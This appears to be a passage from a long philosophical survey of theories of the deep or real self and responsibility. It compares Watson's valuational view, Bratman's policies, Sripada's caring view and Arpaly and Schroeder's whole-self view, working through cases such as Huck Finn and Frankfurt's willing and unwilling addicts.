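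This is an advantage over Frankfurt's view, but judgments of worth share it with all other beliefs. To stand behind a judgment is to think it true. A man who believes that whales are mammals stands behind that belief too, and it tells us almost nothing about who he is. Someone could believe that a certain life is best and still not side with that life.

### Piper's objections

Piper (1985), in *Two Conceptions of the Self*, argues that Watson only moved the regress from desires to values. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that he would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as definitive of a good, fulfilling and defensible life. A life that really is defensible needs no further justification, but Piper points out that calling a life defensible does not make it so. She supposes that her favourite activity is howling at the moon. Watson's account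 allows this to be definitive of the good life for her, yet anyone else could reasonably ask why she should live that way. People do not ask this about friendship or intellectual stimulation. Piper suspects that some standard of rational intelligibility explains the difference, and Watson does not provide one.

This objection confuses what justifies Piper's judgment with what makes it hers. The judgment needs reasons behind it to be justified, but it can be hers without being justified. People have foolish and wicked values, and a theory of which attitudes are a person's own has to allow for that. If Piper calmly and honestly thought that howling at the moon was the best way to spend her evenings, we would doubt that she was right, but not that the judgment was hers. But Watson can give this reply only if he accepts that a person's values need not be rational in any demanding sense. He then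 cannot explain the authority of values over desires by saying that values are rational and desires are not.

Piper's other objection is harder to answer. Watson describes two independent sources of motivation within one person, then assumes that the person sides with his values. Piper thinks this is an open question, because someone who acts on a desire she disapproves of still has an outcome in mind, intends it and works to bring it about. Piper concludes that whichever source causes the action expresses the person's self at that moment. In a note to her later book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she credits Wright Neely with making the point before Watson's paper appeared.

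Piper's conclusion is too strong. If every cause of a person's action expresses his self, the unwilling addict expresses himself whenever he takes the drug, and we lose the contrast that a theory of identification was supposed to explain. But her question still needs an answer. She observes that someone who follows his values at the expense of his desires may suffer frustration, regret and alienation, and that a clear conscience may mean little to him by comparison. It is not obvious that such a person identifies with his judgments and is merely troubled by his desires. In Piper's own Kantian solution, rational norms structure and motivate the whole self, so reason does not have to compete with desire for control.

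In the note in her book, Piper also accuses Watson of leaving out self-reflection, because he says that people ask about courses of action and not about themselves. She objects that one consideration in favour of an action is surely that it fits the kind of person we hope to be. Watson can accept this, because his claim was only about the question people usually ask first. A wish to be a generous person can be among the considerations that lead someone to judge a gift worth making.

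### Embracing what one does not judge best

In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), Watson conceded that his earlier paper had wrongly equated valuing something with judging it good. A person can fully embrace a course of action that he does not judge best, perhaps because it is fun or thrilling, without feeling overpowered.

A climber in her fifties might think that, all things considered, she should give up climbing in winter. Her knees are bad, her family worries, and she believes she could spend the time better. She says all this sincerely when asked, yet every January she packs her ropes and sets off in high spirits. On Watson's 1975 view, her case is like that of the weak-willed drinker or the kleptomaniac, because a desire moves her against her judgment of what is best. But she isn't fighting her love of climbing, and she would be baffled if a friend offered sympathy for it.

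It is more plausible to take the climber at her word than to reinterpret her judgment. If we do, a desire can be hers even though she does not judge it best to act on it. A defender of the 1975 view could insist that she must really think climbing best, and that her stated judgment covers only her health and her duties to her family. That is probably true of some climbers. But if we say it about everyone who acts against a judgment without regret, we are using what people embrace as our evidence of what they judge best, and judgments of worth then cannot explain why some desires are a person's own.

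A person can also judge a way of life good without valuing it. A man may think that a life of scholarship is finer than his own and feel no more drawn to it than to life on a submarine. In 1975, Watson would have taken this indifference as evidence that the man did not really value scholarship. After the concession, we can say that he judges it valuable without valuing it.

### Inherited judgments and Huck's conscience

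Watson's appeal to what a person would say in a cool and honest moment excludes some judgments that only look like values. Some desires influence a person's evaluations while they last. While the urge to gamble lasts, a gambler may think one more bet is worth making, though he thinks otherwise before and afterwards. In a cool moment he is likely to regret this influence. Drink and drugs can have a similar effect, and Watson suspects that judgments made under their influence are often partly self-deceptive.

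*Free Agency* also deals with attitudes that people absorb from their upbringing. A man raised to think that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it, call it wicked and feel guilty, even when he no longer sees any justification for staying married. Because this attitude rests on his upbringing alone and persists independently of his judgment, Watson classes it with appetites rather than values. In Freudian terms, a person can be as alienated from the demands of the superego as from those of the id.

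Watson can't treat Huck's conscience like this man's aversion to divorce, though both come from upbringing. The man no longer sees any justification for his aversion, but Huck does see one for reporting Jim. He sincerely thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. On the 1975 view, then, Huck values reporting Jim, and he acts against his own standpoint when he protects him.

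Watson might reply that Huck is hardly in a cool moment, with slave-hunters alongside and his friend's freedom at stake, and that perhaps he would judge differently if he had time to think. But then we would be crediting Huck with values he might have had, not the ones he has. We also do not know what more thought would produce. Given his upbringing, it might only have made him better at defending slavery.

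Watson also cannot dismiss Huck's judgment merely because other people taught it to him, since most of us learned most of our values that way. In his introduction to *Free Will* (1982), he raised this kind of problem against Frankfurt. He argued that the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth, might well have second-order volitions and act on them. In a footnote, he admitted that the point applies equally to his own 1975 paper. Conditioning could give a person a valuational system that matched his motivational system perfectly, and by that paper's account he could still be free.

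### Bratman's policies

*Desires and Beliefs* credits the philosopher Michael Bratman with developing both Frankfurt's idea and Watson's. Bratman starts from the fact that people make plans. His *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) describes adults as agents who reflect on their motives, form plans and policies that organise what they do over time, and see themselves as the same people who begin a project and later complete it.

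A policy is a general plan for what to do in a certain kind of situation, such as a plan never to drink before driving. A *self-governing policy* is a plan for how much weight to give a consideration when deliberating, or whether to count a desire as a reason at all. On one version of Bratman's view, a person endorses a desire when she has a policy of treating it as a reason, is prepared to follow that policy, and has no conflicting policy about which desires to treat as reasons.

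According to a review of Bratman's collection *Structures of Agency*, he appeals to policies to solve the problem that Watson found in Frankfurt's hierarchy. A policy is a kind of intention, and people normally keep an intention until they have reason to reconsider it. A policy therefore links what a person decides this year with what she does five years later. Bratman thinks this continuity makes policies better suited than passing desires to help make someone who she is.

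Bratman also thinks that judgments of value often leave a choice open. Ines, for example, trained as a doctor and is also a gifted cellist. She can take over a village medical practice or join a quartet that tours for most of the year. She wants to do both. After thinking hard, she judges that the two lives would be equally good, and she chooses the medical practice.

On Watson's view, her valuational system includes the judgment that either life is worth choosing, but no judgment about which one to choose. This is not irrational, and Watson allows that a person's standpoint may not be completely determinate. But suppose that after five years in the village she feels a strong urge to leave and join the quartet, which still has a place for her. Another doctor is ready to replace her, so her patients would not suffer, and she still thinks that the two lives are equally good. If she resigns,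 she does nothing that she judges to be worse. On the 1975 view, we therefore have no reason to say that her commitment to the village was any more her own than the urge to leave.

Frankfurt can describe Ines's original choice of the village as forming a second-order volition, in which she wanted her desire to practise there to be the one that moved her. But on that Tuesday she may also want her urge to leave to move her. She would then have two conflicting second-order volitions, and the 1971 theory gives the older one no special authority. On Frankfurt's 1992 account, she is ambivalent, and there is no fact about which side she is on.

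Bratman's account fits her situation better. When Ines settled in the village, she adopted a policy of giving her patients' needs great weight when thinking about her work. She treats her love of touring as a reason to play at summer festivals but not to leave. This policy does not commit her to thinking village life is better, and she would not think a friend in her position had made a mistake by joining the quartet. But it has shaped five years of decisions. If she resigns on impulse without reconsidering the policy, she goes against something she settled for herself, though not against her values. She can also reconsider the policy and drop it, and then leaving would be her own choice too.

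Policies are a good addition to Watson's theory, but they do not fully answer his objection to Frankfurt. A man who grew up poor may have a strict policy of counting every expense as a reason against a purchase. Sixty years later he is comfortably off and has come to hate the policy, but he still follows it and has never adopted a policy against it. It isn't clear that the policy is still his own. Bratman's requirement that a person's policies should not conflict does not help, because the man's policy conflicts with a feeling rather than with another policy. If Bratman allows that feeling to count, he has to explain which feelings can undermine a policy and which are merely temptations to break it.

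Bratman's view also gives a different result about Huck. After lying to the slave-hunters, Huck reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had handed Jim over, and decides that from then on he will do "whichever come handiest at the time". This is a rough self-governing policy, since he resolves to stop weighing right against wrong. If he kept to it, his conscience would lose the authority it has on Watson's 1975 view. But the policy does not favour Jim either, because one day it might be handier to give him up. And Huck had already protected Jim before he adopted the policy, so his wish to protect him did not depend on it, any more than it depended on a judgment that protecting him was right.

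## The caring view: what one cares about

The obvious explanation of why Huck protects Jim is that he cares about him. In *Self-expression*, Sripada (2015) builds a theory of the deep self on such explanations. He holds that a person's deep self consists of their cares, and that a person is morally responsible for an action only if it expresses at least one of them.

Sripada arrives at this view partly by criticising Watson's. A man with a puritanical upbringing might judge that sexual pleasure is forbidden. Sripada thinks this judgment reflects the man's upbringing and not his own point of view, so a theory that equates the deep self with a person's judgments has to say which judgments count. Watson counts the ones a person would make in a cool and honest moment, but this man might make the same judgment even then. Stricter conditions, such as having no false beliefs and making no mistakes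 in reasoning, would probably run into counterexamples too, as similar conditions already have in theories that define a person's good as what they would want under ideal conditions.

Watson could reply that the judgment is the man's own wherever he got it. To answer Watson, we need to know what the judgment lacks that would have made it part of the man's deep self, and the account of cares is meant to explain this.

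### What a care does

Sripada defines a care by its functional role, meaning what it disposes a person to do, think and feel. Most desires serve other desires, in chains that often end in a care. For example, Katya, a student, wants to catch a bus to get to class, and wants to get to class because she needs organic chemistry for her medical degree. She wants the degree to become a competent doctor, and she wants that because she cares about relieving suffering.

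A care has four kinds of effect. To compare them with the effects of a craving, suppose the unwilling addict has a young daughter whom he loves.

A care motivates a person to act for the sake of the thing cared about. The addict helps his daughter for her own sake. This does not yet distinguish his love from his craving, because he may also want the drug for its own sake.

Caring also involves commitment. As Frankfurt said in his later work, someone who cares about a thing wants to go on caring about it. Sripada imagines a pill that would erase an attitude. The addict would gladly take one to erase his craving. If he lost custody of his daughter and missing her became unbearable, he might consider taking one to end his love for her. But part of him would want to keep that love, and he would feel its disappearance as a loss.

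Caring about something disposes a person to judge that it is good and that there are reasons to promote it. The addict thinks he has good reason to go to his daughter's school play. He may see no reason to take the drug, except that it would quiet the craving.

Finally, a person's emotions depend on how the things they care about are faring. The addict is frightened when his daughter is ill and proud when she does well. Craving also makes him anxious when his supply runs out, but he doesn't feel the same range of emotions about the drug. Sripada credits David Shoemaker's article "Caring, Identification, and Agency" (2003) with developing this connection between caring and emotion. The connection helps explain how a care can guide someone who hasn't stopped to evaluate anything, since fear directs his attention to a threat before he has thought about it.

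Sripada argues that an attitude with these effects is the person's own because having them is just what it is for something to matter to someone, and nobody could be alienated from a thing that mattered to them in all these ways. The claim about alienation is slightly too strong. A woman may still love a man who mistreated her. Part of her wants to go on loving him, she keeps finding good in him, and her mood rises and falls with his. Yet she may regard this love as an affliction and see a therapist to try to end it. The commitment that caring requires guarantees only that part of her sides with the love. That may be enough to make the love her own, because it already makes it very different from a muscle spasm.

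Agnieszka Jaworska has another argument, which Sripada considers complementary to his own. Cares help to connect periods of a person's life, and on a broadly Lockean theory of personal identity, such connections make someone the same person over time. Jaworska borrows Bratman's claim that whatever sustains these connections belongs to the person in the way that a theory of identification requires. Bratman was thinking of plans and policies, which a person has to adopt, whereas people often come to care about things without deciding to. But continuity alone cannot make an attitude someone's own, since a hated addiction may connect forty years of a person's life more tightly than anything else in it.

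### Caring without reflection

Jaworska also argued in a 1999 article that many patients with Alzheimer's disease can still value things. Sripada adapts two examples from her later work: a young child who comforts a crying parent, and a partially senile woman who enjoys helping to prepare a meal for her family. Even if the woman could no longer say what makes a life good or follow an argument about it, she might still beam when her family enjoyed the food and be hurt if someone sent her out of the kitchen.

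Sripada says that Frankfurt's view cannot explain why the woman's cooking expresses her self, because forming second-order volitions takes sophisticated reflection. That is unfair to Frankfurt, who allowed that people can form them without much thought. But the woman may have no preference about which of her desires moves her, and Frankfurt classed very young children as wantons because they lack such preferences. On the caring view, her wish to cook is her own, which gives her relatives a reason to accommodate it beyond keeping her occupied.

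### When an action expresses a care

A care can cause an action that does not express it. Sripada describes a man named Jimmy whose son has gone missing in Afghanistan. Jimmy worries so much that he gets a headache and takes an aspirin. His care for his son is a cause of his taking the aspirin, but taking it does not express that care.

On Sripada's account, an action expresses a person's self if and only if it expresses a motive that is one of their cares. It expresses a motive if and only if that motive pushes strongly enough towards that action during the mental processes that produce it. Jimmy's love for his son would push him towards telephoning the embassy, but it does not push him towards aspirin.

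A care can shape a person's habits without her knowledge. A woman called Yuko smiles at a stranger, and he smiles back. Because she cares about other people's happiness, this pleases her, and the pleasure reinforces her tendency to smile at people she meets. Sripada thinks the resulting habit expresses her care even if she doesn't notice that she is smiling.

Emotions can express cares too. In another of his examples, a film director who cares only about his own success goes to an awards ceremony with his son, who adores him and has followed him into the profession. The son wins a prestigious award, and the father feels nothing but jealousy. He did not choose this jealousy and may not endorse it, but it is his own because his wish to outshine everyone made him see the award as something that should have been his. Views that require endorsement or control by one's considered judgment have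 difficulty with such cases. They also have difficulty explaining why we routinely hold people responsible for forgetting a friend's birthday or being amused by something they shouldn't be.

The caring view risks making it too easy for an action to express what one cares about. Jill goes to an amusement park on a whim and says that the idea came from nowhere. Sripada answers that something about the park probably attracted her, such as the company of her friends or the joy of the rides, and that she cares about these things. This is plausible about Jill, but if cares can be as general as caring about joy or pleasure, almost every action may be supported by some care.

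### When two cares conflict

Sripada argues that caring about two things one cannot have together is not irrational in the way that believing two things is when one also believes they cannot both be true. He calls this situation of conflicting cares "the human predicament". He therefore proposes a *mosaic* conception of the deep self, on which it can contain cares that oppose each other. It can also contain bad cares, since people care about things that are worthless, self-destructive or evil. Anyone who denies this is confusing what a person is like with what that person would ideally be like.

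An action needs the support of only one care to express the self, even if most of the others oppose it. Sripada imagines a woman who is devoted to her husband but also vain, and who flirts with a handsome colleague. If we somehow added up all her cares, they would weigh against flirting. The flirting still seems to express something about her, because her vanity is part of her.

The mosaic conception also explains actions that are out of character. Jeeves almost always defers to his disagreeable boss, and he really cares about satisfying people in authority. One day, after an especially biting insult, he angrily tells the boss to back off. Sripada suggests that Jeeves may also care about being treated with some respect, although he seldom shows it. If so, the outburst is his own. It would be alien to him if a mental disorder had put him in a blind rage that none of his cares supported.

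The caring view treats weakness of will similarly. A dieter who cares about her health may eat a cake against her better judgment because she is also self-indulgent and cares too little about her future. Her lapse expresses these flaws, whereas a compulsive action expresses no part of the person. This would improve on Watson's view, since he had admitted that his distinction between valuing and desiring could not separate weakness from compulsion.

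The mosaic conception supports Millman's suggestion that the real Pierpont is the one in conflict. Pierpont clearly cares about his faith. If he also longs to share his life with a man, and part of him would mourn that longing if it disappeared, then both sides of the conflict are his. Sripada allows that a person may rank one care above another, but he thinks people are sometimes simply torn. There is then no single answer about which side is really Pierpont's, as on Chen's version of Frankfurt's view. That matters less if we only want to know whether he is responsible for what he does.

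George's case depends on why he feels a pull toward discrimination. If the pull is a bare reaction that he would be entirely glad to lose, it is external to him. If it comes from an attachment to people like himself that he would be sorry to give up, it expresses a care, however much he disapproves of it. Since cares can be bad, the same test applies to the man in a racist culture who feels a pull toward equality.

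### Frankfurt's addicts again

The unwilling addict gets pleasure from the drug and presumably cares about pleasure, so the one-care test implies that his taking the drug expresses his deep self. Sripada avoids this result by appealing to *priorities*, which are settled rankings among a person's cares. He introduces them to explain indifference, as when a young father goes to a dance club on the night of his daughter's birthday party. The father's absence expresses how far he ranks partying above her. The unwilling addict ranks his health and relationships far above a brief high, so Sripada concludes that his taking the drug does not express his self.

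This is hard to reconcile with what Sripada says about the dieter, who may also rank her health far above the taste of cake. He could answer that she also has a conflicting ranking that favours present pleasure, and that the addict has no such ranking. But then he needs evidence of it besides her giving in, because the addict gave in too.

*What is the Difference between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?* distinguishes the two differently. On reflection, a weak-willed person would see some reason to act on her desire besides getting rid of it, and a compulsive person would not. The dieter would probably admit that the cake's taste was worth something. If the addict wants the drug only to stop the craving, his action is compulsive.

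Sripada (2017) uses Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts to decide between theories of responsibility. Neither man can control his drug-taking, so a theory that bases responsibility on control must treat them alike. They differ in whether the drug-taking expresses the self. Sripada defends Frankfurt's verdict that the willing addict is responsible and the unwilling addict is not. He stipulates that the willing addict cannot resist his craving but can still reason perfectly well about what to do. The addict weighs drugs against family, friendship and work, and prefers drugs. The craving alone would make him take the drug, but his considered preference also supports taking it.

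Many readers share this verdict, but perhaps not for Sripada's reason. *Responsibility and Addiction* argues that such cases invite implicit assumptions about addiction, wrongdoing and control. Readers can easily picture the willing addict neglecting his children and the unwilling addict struggling heroically, and then blame the willing addict for the neglect. They may also suspect that the addiction itself produced his love of the drug. In a fairer comparison, both men would harm the same people to the same degree and have equally sound judgment. The unwilling addict would probably still seem less blameworthy, but the difference might be much smaller.

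### The recovering addict

Real addicts are seldom like either of Frankfurt's. Pickard argues that drug cravings are not irresistible and that they come in three kinds: cue-induced, goal-focused and attachment-based. If attachment can produce craving, an addict may still care about what he is trying to give up.

McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, bases an objection on this possibility. He quotes two drug users from an earlier study, one who loved using and disliked only what came with it, and another who would never regret taking heroin and counted two years on it among the best of their life. He says many people in treatment still want to get high for its own sake, feel a sense of loss at the thought of giving it up, judge being high to be good, and have the emotions that go with caring about it. They therefore meet all of Sripada's conditions. When they relapse,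 they express a flawed care, so the theory implies that they are weak-willed and responsible. McConnell finds this counterintuitive because a life of repeated relapse appears so miserable.

He suggests several replies on Sripada's behalf. One is that some cares are inauthentic, for instance because a drug causes abnormal surges of dopamine that exaggerate both the desire to be high and its apparent value. But Sripada defines a care by its effects, not its origin. If Sripada excluded some cares for their origin, he would have to say which cares count, just as he asked Watson to say which judgments count.

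Alternatively, the struggling addict might care about being high at some times and not at others. McConnell calls this "care-shift" and suggests that lasting cares have a better claim to belong to the deep self. That is reasonable if stability is a matter of degree, but it would be wrong to require a long history, because people can care deeply about someone they met a few weeks ago.

The most promising of his suggestions is that responsibility comes in degrees. A person would be less responsible for acting on a care that conflicts with most of their other cares than for acting on one that fits with them. The addict's relapse would still express something about him, but much less than if he were delighted with his habit.

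Sripada could also accept more of McConnell's conclusion than McConnell expects. A relapse can be attributable to someone even if nobody should reproach him for it. His misery is a reason for sympathy, and the difficulty of stopping is a reason for leniency, but neither shows that his love of the drug is external to him. Someone who loved using the drug would probably find it odd to be told that the love was not really his.

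### Acting on a judgment without a care behind it

Rudy-Hiller's *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* raises the opposite problem, that the theory lets some people off too easily. In *inverse enkrasia*, the counterpart of Huck's inverse akrasia, a person does wrong by following a mistaken judgment that goes against what they care about. Huck would be an example if he overcame his reluctance and handed Jim over. Another example is a young admirer of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness. She is generous by nature but scornfully refuses to volunteer for a charity because she thinks a good Randian would refuse. Both people seem blameworthy, but by hypothesis neither action expresses a care, so on Sripada's theory neither person is responsible.

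A natural reply is that some care must be involved. Perhaps this Huck cares about property rights and the Randian cares about not being a conformist. Rudy-Hiller answers that one can almost always find a care by redescribing the action, and that the same kind of redescription would make the unwilling addict responsible because he cares about pleasure. He argues that we can draw a line only by picking out a "focal care", which in these cases matches the content of the person's judgment. For Huck, that would be a care about slavery.

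This restriction is hard to justify. Sripada's account is concerned with the motives that supported the action, which need not match what the person says in its defence. If Huck hands Jim over because he wants respectable people to approve of him, his action expresses that wish even if he talks only of right and wrong. Whether he wants their approval, and whether that wish moved him, are factual questions about him, so we would not be redescribing his action to suit the theory.

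But perhaps no care supported the action. Rudy-Hiller distinguishes accepting a norm, which involves one's cares, from being in the grip of a norm, which can move a person through habit or social pressure alone. Someone who has kept kosher since childhood may suddenly realise that the rules mean nothing to them. If a norm can grip Huck in this way, he might betray Jim without caring about slavery, property or anyone's approval, and it is hard to believe that this would excuse him.

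Shoemaker's later "ecumenical" view includes evaluative judgments in the deep self alongside cares, though Shoemaker accepts that some judgments are products of false consciousness and do not express the self. Rudy-Hiller replies that if judgments must be connected to cares to express the self, the problem returns, and if they need no such connection, the deep self no longer explains anything.

Defenders of the caring view could drop the claim that people are responsible only for what expresses their cares, and the view could still be right about which attitudes are a person's own. We could then blame Huck for betraying Jim and still say that his wish to protect Jim was more truly his own than the judgment he acted on.

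### Telling a care from a strong desire

Sripada holds that there is always a fact about whether an attitude is a care, and that people can be wrong about their own cares. He says the puritan in his example wrongly thinks he cares about sexual propriety, and may really care about pleasing his family and church. But the puritan condemns sex, abstains from it and presumably feels guilty when tempted, which from the outside looks very much like caring about propriety.

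To find out whether the puritan cares about propriety or his church's approval, we would have to see what he did when the two no longer coincided, for example if he moved abroad or his church changed its teaching. If his disapproval faded within a few months, he probably cared about the church's approval, but if he left the church in protest, he cared about propriety. An observer who thinks his views are silly may be tempted to skip this test and assume that they are not really his.

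Strong, stable desires are harder to classify when a person wants something for its own sake. A man who has smoked for forty years wants cigarettes in this way, panics when he runs out, and thinks well of smoking while he is doing it. The pill test is more informative if we put it to him when he has just smoked and is calm. He may say that he would take the pill at once and miss nothing, which suggests a mere craving. Or he may hesitate because he and his late wife ended every day by smoking together. He may then care more about the memory of those evenings than about tobacco, and we could check by asking whether another way of preserving that memory would satisfy him.

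Even good tests can miss a care. Since a care is a set of dispositions, Sripada allows that a person can have one that never shows because something blocks it, just as a poison is still poisonous when an antidote stops it from doing harm. A severely depressed mother may feel nothing when her son comes home and still care about him. Evidence that she cares would have to come from how she felt before the depression or after it lifted.

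Some of the four kinds of effect can also be weak while others are strong. A retired teacher may keep up a garden for its own sake and be proud when it flourishes, but feel only mild regret at the thought of losing interest in it. Sripada's definition sets no minimum level of regret for gardening to count as one of her cares, so in some cases there may be no sharp line between a care and a long-lasting desire.

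## The whole-self view: no part is privileged

Sripada has to distinguish cares from other desires because only cares belong to the deep self on his theory. Arpaly and Schroeder don't have to, because in "Praise, Blame and the Whole Self" (1999) they treat every belief and desire a person has as part of that person, including appetites, prejudices and passing urges. On their view, an attitude still reveals more about someone the better it is *integrated* with the rest of the personality.

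### What integration is

A belief or desire is well integrated to the extent that it is deep and does not conflict with other deep beliefs and desires. Arpaly and Schroeder assign praise and blame based on how well integrated the attitudes behind an action are, regardless of whether those attitudes are rational or appetitive.

Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, explains the depth of a concern partly by distinguishing it from endorsement and from intensity of feeling. Lisa may care deeply about Todd while believing that she shouldn't, or without realising that she does. A thirsty woman may feel her desire for a soda more keenly than her concern for her friends and still care more about her friends.

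Arpaly offers three signs of depth, which she considers only modestly reliable. A deep concern affects a person's emotions and what she notices, as when a bird lover spots a bird on a roof that other people miss. It is also hard to stop her from acting on it. Sripada looks for similar effects, but he uses them to decide whether an attitude belongs to the deep self at all.

The whole-self view also has to explain how attitudes conflict. Someone who loves both sport and philosophy faces a conflict when a basketball game and a talk fall on the same evening, but only because of the timetable. If someone loves philosophy and also craves the life of a "simple soul", the contents of the two attitudes are opposed. Arpaly calls this an *essential* conflict and thinks it can make a concern half-hearted, whereas a scheduling clash does not. Ines could therefore be wholly devoted to both medicine and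 music, even though she could not both run a village practice and tour with a quartet.

### How Huck's sympathy can be more his own

How this applies to Huck depends on what moves him to protect Jim. Bennett thinks Huck is merely soft-hearted and cannot bear to see a man in chains. Arpaly agrees that such a reflex would earn him no praise, and compares it to people's weakness for animals with big eyes. But on her reading, Jim shares Huck's language, superstitions and gaps in knowledge, and their conversations on the raft give Huck the impression that Jim is a person just like himself. Huck never thinks this over, but it affects how he treats Jim. His reluctance to hand Jim over is then largely a response to the fact that Jim is a person, which is also what makes protecting him right.

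To show that this concern is deep, Arpaly compares Huck with Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. By her account, Goebbels complained of attacks of "weakness of will" in which he pitied the regime's victims. She imagines that he gives in one evening, when he is tired, and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. He and Huck both act against their own judgment, and we can suppose that they act for the same reasons. But Goebbels usually overcame his pity easily, and it prevails here only because he is exhausted. Huck is not exhausted, and his sympathy prevails just after he has resolved to turn Jim in.

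Huck's sympathy conflicts with his belief that helping Jim is stealing. The deeper that belief is, the more the conflict lowers the sympathy's integration. But Huck has never examined the belief, and his respect for property is weak, since he takes other people's melons and chickens on the same journey. His verdict against helping Jim conflicts with his friendship, with the way he sees Jim and with much of what he does on the raft. The sympathy therefore seems better integrated than the verdict.

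The weak point in this argument is Huck's guilt. Arpaly counts emotions among the signs of depth, and Huck's guilt is severe and keeps returning. She infers that his racist attitudes are shallow from the strength of his concern for Jim, but an attitude can be outweighed without being shallow. A safer conclusion is that both attitudes are his, though his concern for Jim is more fully his own. Arpaly can accept this, since she says that Huck would be a better person if his convictions were not appalling.

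### Inverse akrasia as an argument

Many readers think Huck deserves credit for lying to the slave-hunters, which he does out of sympathy and against his own judgment. If only what a person endorses on reflection is really his own, then Huck's judgment is his own, but his sympathy is a force that overpowers him. He would deserve no more credit for the lie than for a reflex that happened to help someone. But if these readers are right, and if people deserve credit only for what comes from them, his sympathy must be his own even though he does not endorse it.

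Huck did not train himself to feel as he does, so our praise for him cannot be indirect praise for such training, as a defender of reflection could claim. Arpaly adds the example of a student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, preaches selfishness, and then loses sleep helping other students. We usually regard people like this as good people who are bad at abstract thinking, and we do not suppose that they became good by working on their characters.

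The argument requires only that in some cases a motive earns credit without endorsement, not that impulse is generally more authentic than reflection. Arpaly borrows Donald Davidson's example of a man who decides not to brush his teeth and then brushes them anyway. Even if brushing was the right thing to do, he may deserve no praise for it. In *Unprincipled Virtue*, Arpaly (2003) later develops the argument into a general account on which people can respond to moral reasons without knowing it.

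Endorsement is also not enough for praise. Arpaly imagines Ron, an extremist who thinks that killing is not generally wrong but that a Jew must not kill a fellow Jew. He very much wants to kill Tamara and refrains only because she is Jewish. He sincerely wants to do what is right and does it, yet he deserves no praise, because her ethnicity is irrelevant to why killing her would be wrong. But Ron's restraint may still be entirely his own. His case counts against reflection as a test of whether someone deserves praise, but not as a test of whether an attitude is the person's own. A defender of reflection could draw the same distinction about Huck, but could then no longer use ownership to explain why he deserves credit.

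The whole-self view also handles the version of the case in which Huck overcomes his reluctance and hands Jim over better than the caring view does. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* counts Arpaly and Schroeder among the theorists this case refutes, while noting that they reject talk of a real self. But on their view, the belief this Huck acts on is part of him, so he can be to blame. Because the belief is poorly integrated, he is less to blame than a wholehearted racist would be, which is very close to Rudy-Hiller's own verdict.

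### When a desire feels foreign

People often say after an outburst that they don't know what got into them. Frankfurt takes this kind of feeling seriously when he compares external desires to spasms. Schroeder and Arpaly wrote about the subject in "Alienation and Externality" (Canadian Journal of Philosophy, 1999). If every attitude is part of the person, the feeling that a desire is foreign is just one more fact about him, and he may have it about a desire that is very much his own.

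In *Responsibility, Applied Ethics, and Complex Autonomy Theories*, Arpaly discusses an example of Velleman's. A man meets an old friend to settle a minor difference, but his replies grow sharper until the two part in anger. He later realises that his grievances had built up into a resolve to end the friendship, and thinks his resentment was speaking, not he. Velleman accepts that the man is responsible, but says this is because he failed to keep watch on his resentment.

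Arpaly replies that he may have had no warning, or may have tried everything he could to stay calm. Vigilance also cannot explain praise. Suppose the friend had been behaving worse and worse, and the man had refused to see it. The outburst might then be a moral step forward, even though it surprised him just as much.

Some desires count against a person even if she has fought them as hard as she can. Someone who hasn't eaten for a day has some excuse for taking a friend's chocolate, but nobody would accept a similar excuse from a sadist who had gone a day without seeing anyone in pain. Arpaly makes a similar point about a woman who is disgusted by people of another race and does her best to control it. The woman is far better than a wholehearted racist, but she is right to think she could be better still. It doesn't follow that anyone should reproach her, since reproach might be cruel and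 make it harder for her to change.

George's wish to be rid of his pull toward discrimination still matters on this view. If the wish comes from a deep belief in equality, it conflicts with the pull and makes the pull less his own. If he only finds the pull embarrassing in front of his colleagues, the wish changes very little. The depth of the attitudes that oppose the pull is what counts, and his feeling that the pull is foreign to him is at most evidence of that depth.

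Feeling that a desire is not one's own is not very good evidence that it isn't, because the feeling has many causes. Arpaly compares remarks such as "this is not really me talking" to "I don't really have a home", which a homeowner might say because she travels too much, lives with hostile people, or misses another place. Similarly, someone may disown a desire because it surprised him, because he is ashamed of it, or because it does not fit how he likes to see himself.

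The father with a sudden urge to kill his son is the hardest case for this account, because the account implies that the urge is part of him. But the urge has almost no depth and conflicts with nearly everything else in him, so Arpaly and Schroeder can say that it reveals next to nothing about who he is. Frankfurt would say that the urge is not his at all. The father might find Frankfurt's answer more comforting, but both answers give other people the same reason not to hold the urge against him.

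### Measuring integration

The unwilling addict raises a more practical difficulty. After twenty years, most of his friends use the drug, he plans his days around it, and he gives in to his craving every time. By Arpaly's signs, the craving is deep, and it fits with much of his life. Integration was supposed to explain what makes an attitude central to who he is, so we cannot use centrality to give his love for his daughter more weight and call it more his own.

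Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that we can examine each attitude before comparing them, by asking what it would take to stop the addict from acting on it, how much else in him would change if it disappeared, and which of his other attitudes it opposes. We do something similar with beliefs. If a geologist stopped believing that the earth is old, she would have to give up most of what she knows about rocks, and we can see this without first deciding that the belief is central to her.

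This works when the signs agree, as they largely do for Goebbels's pity, but less well when they conflict. Huck's guilt suggests that his convictions are deep, while his actions suggest that they are not. Arpaly relies on these signs because philosophers have not agreed on a theory of desire, and she gives no rule for weighing them. She also admits that behaviour is a poor guide to concern, since a lifelong campaigner for global justice may be worse at returning borrowed books than a corrupt lawyer.

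Where the signs leave room for judgment, observers may rely on their own values. In research described on the Oxford University Press blog (2015), people tend to see Huck's good act as more expressive of who he is than a bad act is of someone with a similarly deprived upbringing. But the definition of integration does not favour good attitudes. If George's pull toward discrimination shaped his emotions, attention and actions as thoroughly as Huck's sympathy shapes his, we would have to call it equally deep.

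### New convictions and divided people

Suppose a woman of sixty grew up despising Catholics and gave up the prejudice only last month, after decades of joking about them, distrusting them and avoiding Catholic neighbours. The whole-self view may seem to imply that the prejudice is still more her own than her rejection of it.

Arpaly holds that a concern can be deep without being long-lived. She imagines a teacher who has never cared about his students until he reads Bel Kaufman's novel *Up the Down Staircase* and becomes truly devoted to them. His devotion may be as deep as that of a colleague who has not missed a class in twenty-six years. We wait to see whether it lasts because time is a test of depth, but the test is imperfect, since a person with a comfortable life can be a fair-weather friend for many years.

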